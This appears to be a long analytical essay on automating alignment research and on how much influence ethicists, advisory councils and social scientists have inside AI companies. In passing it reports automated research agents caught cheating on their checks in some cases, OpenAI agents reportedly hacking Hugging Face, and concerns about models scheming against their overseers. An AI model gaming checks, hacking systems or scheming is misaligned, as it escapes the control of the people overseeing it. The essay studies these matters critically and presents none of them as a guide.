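Involving other disciplines has practical value because their checks are likely to make different errors. If five checks are each right only 70% of the time but make independent errors, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If five checks are each right 80% of the time but share every error, the majority is right only 80% of the time. A psychologist's trial of an AI companion, complaints from teachers and an analysis of the model's internals might each be fairly unreliable, but they are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. Five copies of a model may agree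 that the companion is good for teenagers only because they were trained on the same websites.

### What automated researchers can already do

Agents have done very well on problems with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Anthropic says it chose this problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

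In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems that August. They picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five Claude agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and checked its scores. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

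The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models. On the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best suggestion from 28 experienced safety researchers, after about six hours on average. But the researchers had only one attempt each, while the agents could learn from their results and enter the best of about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

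The fixes may also have weakened instruction following. Scores on a test of this ability fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all ten.

Two of the ten failures were social bias and privacy violation, so the agents did make progress on social concerns. They didn't have to decide what those concerns meant, because economists and legislators had done much of that conceptual work years earlier. Some of the bias tests drew on a 2004 experiment in which two economists studied whether employers treated applicants called Emily and Greg better than those called Lakisha and Jamal. A hidden privacy test used the European Union's data protection law.

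Anthropic notes that the experiment didn't measure political bias. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that another automated agent did reduce it, so automation can help with this problem. But someone first had to decide what counts as a politically biased answer, and conservatives and progressives may not accept the same definition.

The August experiment also illustrates how errors could become correlated. Of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique. Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating and judged the simulated conversations that served as a final test. The check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, but it would have missed any trick that Claude models generally fail to notice. Some of the other tests used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which gives some protection against shared errors.

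OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work.

This is impressive, but the agents still need human supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company used an AI system to classify whether the tasks had succeeded, so the success rates depend partly on that system's accuracy.

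In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, allowing six days and $3,000 in AI model costs for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but mixed them with trivial complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

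Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. One grader, David Africa, had also argued publicly in March, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), that AI can't yet judge whether a precise question captures a vague concern, and probably won't be able to within 18 months. But the other grader gave an even lower mark and complained of similar faults. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model also went badly in similar ways.

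The August experiment and the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The most likely explanation is that people had already supplied good tests for the August experiment. This fits the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where many researchers expected AI to have more trouble with ideas than with execution. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. A social question without an agreed test looks much more like the task the agents failed.

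### If intelligence isn't the bottleneck

Better models may learn to judge research well, and progress would then depend on everything else a laboratory has to do. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment. According to this claim, a shortage of intelligence holds alignment research back, so research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters conclude that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

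Researchers who build these agents see a different shortage. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on Anthropic's earlier experiment, that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" because there are too few people to test all the promising ideas.

Both may be right, at different stages. Suppose a safety project takes six weeks of experiments and four weeks of people arranging access, reviewing results and agreeing on what to do. If agents run the experiments 100 times faster, the whole project will take just over four weeks instead of ten, which is only about two and a half times as fast. Even faster agents would save almost no more time. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

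How much this matters for technical research depends on how long those four weeks turn out to be in practice, which a laboratory could measure. For social questions, the slow part is usually larger. A six-month trial of whether an assistant makes people dependent would fit into the critical period only once or twice, however clever the researcher. That leaves little time to discover that the first trial defined dependence wrongly.

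### Can the social questions wait?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that many challenges besides alignment need preparation now. It rejects an argument for postponing these questions, which holds that people need to prepare only for alignment because a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while people could use an aligned one to solve their other problems.

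There are some good reasons to wait. People who make rules for a technology they don't yet understand often make bad ones. In Anthropic's 2023 trial of public rules, for example, the decision to drop a rule about reporting illegal activity made sense only until AI systems could send emails. More capable AI could also help with the work by comparing the labour laws of 100 countries in an afternoon, or by finding cases where two definitions of dependence lead to different verdicts.

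But "aligned" has more than one meaning, which the argument leaves out. A superintelligence that faithfully serves its developer is aligned in the direct sense. The developer could then decide which social problems it works on and whether anyone else sees the answers. People who had put off deciding whom the system should serve would find the decision already made.

A question can safely wait if waiting leaves all the reasonable answers available:

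| Question | How AI could help | What still needs people or time | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as unhealthy dependence? | Compare definitions and find hard cases | Long trials, and users' own accounts of what they have lost | Partly, but agents need a working definition before they train models against it |
| Whom should a system follow when its user and developer disagree? | Predict the effects of each rule | Agreement from people who must live with the rule | No, since every deployed system already follows someone |
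| How much doubt about safety is acceptable? | Estimate the risk more accurately | Consent from people who bear the risk | No, since deployment settles it |
| How should society share the gains from AI? | Design and test tax systems | Votes, and trust in the institutions that pay out | The details can, but governments must keep the power to tax |
| Should people be allowed to copy human minds? | Explore the consequences | Public debate | Yes, as long as nobody makes copies in the meantime |

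Consent is the hardest part to speed up because, as with simulated deliberation, even a perfect prediction of what people would accept isn't their permission. Someone still has to ask them, just as a surgeon has to ask a patient before operating, even when sure the patient will agree.

Other things take time because people have to live through them. Researchers have to wait ten years to learn how a decade with an AI companion affects a child. Even with a well-written statute, a new regulator may need several years of fair decisions before companies and voters trust it.

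Before a company hands alignment research to AI, people should at least decide whom the system follows, how much risk is acceptable, who can stop the work and who may change the definitions that agents use. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent their own measures of alignment, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relied on it. For example, an agent might define dependence as failed attempts to cut back. Many later studies could then improve assistants by that measure while users gradually lost the ability to write on their own.

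The handover may not happen on a single day, since people can delegate one judgement at a time. But OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced its AI intern. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". That same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Eighteen months is enough for a six-month trial and a few citizens' panels if they start soon, but very little time to pass a law and build a regulator that can enforce it.

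## Where the experts work and which decisions they can change

An economist who thinks 18 months is too little time can say so in an article, but to change the schedule she needs to know the company's plans, have the attention of someone with authority, and be able to disagree without risking her income. Few experts have all three. A philosopher on a company's staff may see unreleased models but depends on the company for a salary. A professor can write freely but often can't examine the models she writes about.

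Non-engineers take part in alignment work under six main arrangements. The details depend on contracts that outsiders can rarely read, but the usual terms are roughly these:

| Arrangement | What the experts can see | Who pays them | What they may publish | Power over training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional consultation | Whatever the company shows them | The company or nobody | Depends on any confidentiality agreement | Advice only |
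| Advisory council | Briefings and meetings with staff | Usually the company, if anyone | Depends on the council's terms | Advice only |
| Outside grant | Public models, unless a company offers more | A government, charity or company | Usually their own results | Only if a company adopts the findings |
| Staff position | Internal models and discussions | The company | What the company approves | May shape training, but executives decide on release |
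| Internal institute | Company data and unreleased models | The company | What the company approves | May advise the teams that train models |
| Public body | What companies agree to show or the law requires | Taxpayers | What the government allows | Can stop a release only if it has legal authority |

### Hundreds of moral philosophers

Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" about the rules for ChatGPT. The Atlantic reports that OpenAI gave no further details. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* repeats the claim but describes the philosophers as OpenAI employees. That would be more philosophers than almost any university employs.

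A consultation can last anywhere from a few minutes to months. If 300 philosophers each spent an hour answering questions, OpenAI would have received about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. An hour is long enough to find a bad argument in a draft rule, but too short to study how a model applies that rule in thousands of conversations. Moral philosophers also disagree about a lot, so a company that asks hundreds of them can probably find support for whichever rule it already prefers.

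The claim may well be true, but to tell whether the philosophers made any difference, we would need to know what OpenAI asked them, which drafts they saw and what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI also left this information out of its 2023 promise to engage with interdisciplinary experts.

### The council that opposed adult mode

OpenAI has been much more specific about its advisers on mental health. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names researchers and clinicians who study how technology affects emotions and motivation. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported eight members at the launch, but OpenAI's page now lists six and doesn't explain the change.

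OpenAI had already consulted several of the council's members informally. Members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was also working closely with the council's experts on a feature that lets adults designate a trusted contact. So the council has had some influence on products, mostly on features that OpenAI already wanted to build.

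Under OpenAI's terms, the members advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, while the company remains "responsible for the decisions we make". They meet regularly with staff. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it pays them, whether they may publish their advice, or what happens when they disagree with the company. OpenAI has a decent argument for keeping the final decision, because part-time advisers see only part of a product and can't easily answer for what goes wrong. But advisers need the right to disagree in public more when they have no veto.

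Within hours of OpenAI announcing the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that he hadn't warned his staff. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

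The concern about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

In March OpenAI shelved adult mode with no new release date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting, some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

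The council got the result it wanted, but its advice may have had little to do with that. OpenAI kept going after the members objected and stopped after engineers, staff and investors had raised concerns of their own. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The council may still have helped by giving the other critics a better argument. OpenAI now says it will do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides, which is roughly what a cautious psychologist would have recommended from the start.

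The council and the public also gave OpenAI opposite advice. Participants in the company's 2025 survey on its model rules supported erotica for consenting adults. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because the participants were judging individual requests while the council was thinking about dependence and about children who pass for adults. But if a company asks both groups and has no rule for choosing between them, it can cite whichever one agrees with it.

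OpenAI has since given some outside experts clearer terms. In September 2026, after an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, it announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The group, which OpenAI describes as independent, guides how the company reviews and communicates such results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced outside assessors from four technical organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols for their work provide a secure workplace on site and cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A psychologist who wanted to study how people respond to an unreleased model could work under much the same protocols.

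### Philosophers who help train the model

Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, can influence a model more directly. She has worked at Anthropic since 2021, and the news site Observer reports that she co-wrote Claude's 84-page constitution and leads the company's personality alignment team. In 2019 she and Geoffrey Irving argued that alignment needed social scientists.

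Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so when Askell and her co-authors change a passage, they can change the model's behaviour without first persuading a separate team that ethics matters. Hers is the best-documented case of a non-engineer influencing training. It is harder to tell how much any one passage matters, because the model also learns from a lot of other data. Her published role does not include the power to delay a release.

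Other philosophers have followed the same route. Joe Carlsmith, who published a hopeful essay on automating alignment research in 2025, now works on Claude's character, Observer reports.

Askell expects Claude to do much of this work one day. "Eventually, Claude is going to be a much better philosopher than I am," she told a conference. That might improve the ethical advice Anthropic gets, but the adviser would be a product the company had trained. Its independence would be harder to establish than an employee's, because employees form opinions before they join the company and can resign.

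Iason Gabriel, who questioned whether engineers can solve the technical problem first and choose values later, has worked at DeepMind since 2017. For a time he was the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory, according to the Guardian profile summarised in The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. He now leads DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*.

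Gabriel's publications show that a staff philosopher can discuss the risks of his employer's products in public. His effect on those products is less clear. AInauten's *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, a short summary of the same profile, says that his work appears to have affected Google's Gemini models, including by making them act less like people. This is weak evidence, since a summary of a newspaper article can't show who proposed the change or whether Google would have made it anyway.

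Some philosophers at AI companies also keep a university post. Shevlin's CV (2026) lists current positions as a philosopher at DeepMind and an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A second job makes it easier to leave the first, so someone in his position may feel freer to object. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers of his academic work on human-AI relationships need to know that one of his employers sells AI systems.

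Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no replacement.

OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar had similarly told a conference audience that no AI developer should have a single person as its "moral centre". Her remark supports hiring more ethicists at least as well as it supports having none. Even if everyone is responsible for ethics, someone needs the time and training to do it well, and an engineer with a deadline may have neither.

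### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic brought many of its experts on society together in the Anthropic Institute, which it launched in March 2026 with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams, which test the limits of the company's models, study how people use AI, and track its effects on jobs and the economy.

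Anthropic says the Institute has information that only the builders of advanced AI possess, and promises that the Institute will report candidly on what it learns. This access gives it an advantage over a university. An outside economist usually has to guess from surveys what people use AI for, while the Institute can study the company's own records and see where the next model improves on the last.

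One of the first recruits was Anton Korinek, who helped draw the distinction between direct and social alignment. He is on leave from the University of Virginia and leads a study of how AI could change economic activity. Another early recruit was Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. She connects the economics work to how Anthropic trains and develops its models, so her role is the clearest way for a social finding to change a model. If the economists found that junior programmers learned less with Claude, for example, she could work with the engineers on a version that explained more.

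Anthropic says the Institute's findings will inform how the whole company acts. It doesn't say that the Institute can delay a model or publish without approval. The Institute's head, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic. He can probably get a warning to the chief executive faster than an outside adviser could, but he has more to lose if the warning hurts the business.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was expanding its Public Policy team, which works on subjects where the company has set its own priorities, such as energy and export controls. The team and the Institute have different jobs, and a disagreement between them would be informative. For example, if an Institute economist found that a policy the company supports would harm workers, readers could see whether Anthropic published the study.

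### Grants and governments

Outside grants give researchers more independence but less access. The teams that won OpenAI's grants for public input designed their own methods and reported some awkward findings, but they depended on OpenAI to adopt their recommendations.

The UK's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers, including social scientists, through its Alignment Project. The project's proposals for experiments on raters' biases and tired supervisors show what such researchers could contribute. A psychologist with public money doesn't need funding from the company whose raters she criticises, but she may still depend on its models, which the company can withdraw halfway through her study. Even a very good result changes nothing until someone who trains models uses it, and a company can keep its existing raters after she shows that they reward confident mistakes.

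The AI Security Institute does research and is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to wait, but governments can. The Financial Times reports that concern about AI and digital security led the US government to restrict the release of powerful models. When a US order required Anthropic to disable two models, the company did so within hours.

These interventions concerned security, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if a sociologist warned that a model was weakening people's friendships. A regulator of the kind Dario Amodei proposes, which could block the release of an advanced model, might employ sociologists, but the law would determine whether it could use their evidence. If the statute mentioned only weapons and cyberattacks, sociologists could advise the regulator, but it could not block a release on the basis of their warning.

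### How long OpenAI's units lasted

An expert's influence also depends on whether the unit she works in still exists when her results arrive. OpenAI closed three units concerned with the long-term effects of AI in less than two years:

| Unit | Dates | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Align superintelligent AI | OpenAI moved the work to other teams |
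| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | Its head left and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other roles |

("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

Superalignment lasted ten months of its planned four years. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have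 a lot more to do", according to the Milwaukee Independent.

Leike's team was technical, and one of the richest companies in the field had publicly promised it resources. If that wasn't enough to protect its work, a small group of social scientists without such a promise shouldn't expect to do better.

The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". His estimate depends on whom he counted.

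Two months later Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left as well. Fortune (2024) described his departure as one of a string of resignations, many linked to the company's changing approach to safety. Brundage said he wanted to be less biased and have more freedom to publish. By leaving, he gave up access that outside researchers lack.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained authority in September 2024, when it became an independent oversight committee of the board, according to NBC DFW. OpenAI said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. A psychologist who wanted to stop a launch would therefore do better to convince a member of this committee than a product team. Reviewing a company's safety decisions is a different job from inventing ways to align a superintelligence, though The Indian Express' *After superalignment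 and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* treats the committee as a replacement for the superalignment team.

Journalists disagree about what Mission Alignment did. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the first report of the closure, says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes a team that worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI, and said this work continues across the company. Data Phoenix's account falls between Platformer's and TechCrunch's, reporting that the team also checked whether OpenAI's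 internal operations were consistent with its mission.

OpenAI's account seems more accurate than TechCrunch's. TechCrunch's description includes making systems follow human intent under adversarial conditions, a large technical programme that seven people hired to promote a mission were unlikely to be given. So the closure probably didn't reduce the company's technical safety research much. If Data Phoenix is right, though, OpenAI also lost some people whose job was to notice when the company's conduct didn't match its promises.

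The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, assigned to study how the world will change in response to AI. He had left by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the company's recent personnel changes more to strategy than to the industry's usual turnover. Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team at OpenAI now publishes on similar questions, so the company hasn't abandoned the subject.

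OpenAI also reorganised its main safety teams that summer. They now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Fortune (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives a fair account of both sides of this kind of merger. Safety staff who work alongside the people building a model can spot a problem before it becomes hard to fix, while staff in a separate team can more easily oppose a manager who wants to release the model. The same is true of psychologists and economists, so a company could reasonably want some in each place. The article also warns against assuming that everyone who left did so for the same reason.

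OpenAI may be right when it says the work continues across the company, but outsiders have little way to check. People notice when a team closes because it has a leader and a head count. If a dozen engineers each spend an afternoon a month on ethics instead, they could all stop without anyone outside finding out.

Frequent reorganisation does the most damage to slow research. If Leike's team had started a two-year study of human supervision of AI on the day OpenAI announced the team, the study would have finished 14 months after the team closed. Another team might have taken it over, but only if the manager there wanted the results.

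### Ethics-washing, and how to tell

Critics call it ethics-washing when a company uses ethicists to look responsible without changing what it does. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) makes this charge bluntly, arguing that AI companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. The accusation isn't new. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later.

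*To Land a Job in AI, Try Reading Kant*, an article in Wired, raises the milder question of whether a salary from an AI company might compromise a philosopher's research. This could happen even if everyone is honest. A company can hire people who already find its plans reasonable, then encourage them to work on topics that suit it. For instance, machine consciousness is a serious philosophical problem, but a company that employs someone to study it also suggests to the public that its product is very advanced.

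Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies are "hiring good people" who investigate the issues, rather than public relations types. He once taught Shevlin, so he knows how good at least one of them is, but he isn't a neutral judge. His reply addresses the claim that these philosophers are mouthpieces, but not the worry that they have no power, since a company can ignore its philosophers however good they are.

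*Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) makes a different complaint about the critics, which is that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. OpenAI, for example, planned adult mode partly because it expected many people to want it. But users and companies don't share the responsibility equally, because a lonely user can't see the age detection system's error rate or decide whether to launch the feature. The Wired article also quotes Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warning of "a big risk" when a philosopher takes a job at an AI laboratory, so he isn't simply defending the companies.

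The charge is too easy to make if every possible fact supports it. A critic could call a company careless for hiring no ethicists and hypocritical for hiring ten. To be fair to the companies, critics have to say what evidence would change their minds.

A dated record of what the experts advised, whether the company had already decided, and what it did next would help most. For adult mode, much of this record exists because newspapers obtained it, and it shows that Altman announced the feature three months before the council's January briefing. The cost of following the advice also matters. A company might accept a suggestion to reword a message to parents from anyone, because the change costs almost nothing. Giving up a profitable product on the experts' advice would be much better evidence that their advice counts.

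Even a good record can mislead about experts' influence. In an invented example, a council reviews 40 planned features and objects to ten. The company drops four of those ten (40%) but only three of the other 30 (10%), which suggests that the council had influence. But if investors had also objected to the four dropped features, and the company launched all six that only the council opposed, the council may have changed nothing. Cases in which only the experts objected are the most revealing.

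The best evidence that the Anthropic Institute can publish findings that hurt the company would be for it to publish one, such as a careful trial in which Claude made its users worse at their jobs. If it never does, that could mean either that Claude is harmless or that the company withholds bad results. The Institute would therefore be more convincing if it registered its studies publicly before it knew the results.

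Influence on training is the easiest kind to test. Anthropic could train two copies of a model, one on the full constitution and one on a version without a passage that Askell wrote, and compare how they behave. This would show whether the passage affects the model, but not whether Anthropic would have kept the passage if it had made Claude less popular.

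## Why technical and social researchers seldom work together

To test whether one passage of a constitution changes a model, a company needs a philosopher who knows what the passage should do and an engineer who can train one copy of the model with the passage and one without it. Such partnerships are uncommon, judging by who writes papers together.

The best evidence concerns the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers mostly study whether capable systems will behave as intended, including whether they might deceive people or escape control. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and who should be held responsible for them. This divide only roughly matches the one between engineers and social scientists, since many computer scientists design algorithms for fairness and some philosophers work on superintelligence.

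### Counting who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

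A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified authors the same way, by adding up the terms in their papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

They found that 83.1% of these links stayed within one community. With two groups of roughly equal size, only about half would do so by chance.

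However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) were mixed, and the 83.1% figure doesn't seem to include them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the two communities, those rates imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 links internal, or 83.1%, so the calculation probably left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

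The study is therefore good evidence that safety specialists seldom write with ethics specialists. It is weaker evidence that the whole field is split, because half of the regular authors have used terms from both lists. The study labels these authors "mixed", but that label is broad enough to cover someone with nine papers on jailbreaks and one that mentions data privacy.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people and would collapse without them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, because prolific authors are central to almost any network.

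Their table doesn't support their further claim that the real connections decay much faster than those in randomised networks when the best-connected authors leave. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. They connect an even smaller share of pairs within ethics, 15.0%, so ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to each other as well as separated from safety researchers.

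The study covers only conferences, and economists and lawyers mostly publish elsewhere, so it doesn't show how often they work with engineers. They may do so even less often.

### What the papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers were about instead of who wrote them. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citations to 11 influential works. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted those into eight kinds of risk.

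The largest group of the 383 papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems tampering with their own rewards, and included the few papers about human extinction. Kasirzadeh adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that about two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should stop equating AI safety with preventing extinction, because this drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They would rather treat AI safety as the latest field in a long tradition of safety work that includes aviation and drug safety.

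This might make the field more welcoming, but the result depends heavily on the search terms, because searching for "robust" turns up many papers about noise. The review also left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss superintelligence at length. It shows that published safety research is broad, but it is weaker evidence about the people who work on superintelligence. A broad field can still have little use for social scientists, since problems such as mislabelled images don't require their expertise.

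*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) corrected some of this with a larger comparison. It covered the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, with many of the safety papers coming from AI companies and other laboratories. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers on anticipating risks from more capable systems. Both raised concerns about transparency, research that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

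These shared subjects are promising, though researchers can use the same word for different projects. An ethics researcher who asks for transparency may want a bank to explain why it refused a loan, while a safety researcher may want to read a network's internals for signs of deception, and the same tool might not help both.

### Three meanings of alignment

The word "alignment" causes more confusion than "transparency". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment. The first two, task reliability and social judiciousness, are close to direct and social alignment respectively. The third, takeover avoidance, means that a very capable system doesn't pursue goals that people would regret.

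They argue that these aims can conflict. Suppose engineers train a model to make fewer factual errors. Users get better answers and spread less misinformation, so the change helps with the first two aims. But someone worried about a takeover may object that a better-informed model would also be better at scheming against the people who oversee it.

Jha and colleagues show that such conflicts are possible, but they don't measure how common they are. They suggest studying how often a change that reduces errors also improves the skills needed for scheming. They concede that some work, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, serves several aims at once.

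The meaning of "safety" has also expanded. Fearnley and Habli (2025) map this expansion in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* and argue that it has both benefits and drawbacks for researchers. A psychologist who studies wellbeing may now find a place on a safety team, but her colleagues may be less sure what the team is for.

A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. Valenzuela and Harding write in their report, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), that speakers did not agree on how to define alignment or how to achieve it. One speaker, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, said that alignment research wrongly assumes a single set of human needs and desires. Another, Mark Riedl, wanted AI to follow the norms of the community it was working in, but the audience asked who in the community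 would decide them.

Researchers could easily clear up much of the confusion by saying what they want to align and with what. They disagree more about what to do after that. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks, shared tests and mixed panels of reviewers. Jha and colleagues think it is too early to unify the fields and want separate reviewers for each kind of alignment. Specialists are probably better judges of a paper that is only about scheming. But if an engineer claims that a new training method also makes a chatbot fairer, at least one reviewer should know something about fairness.

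### What counts as evidence

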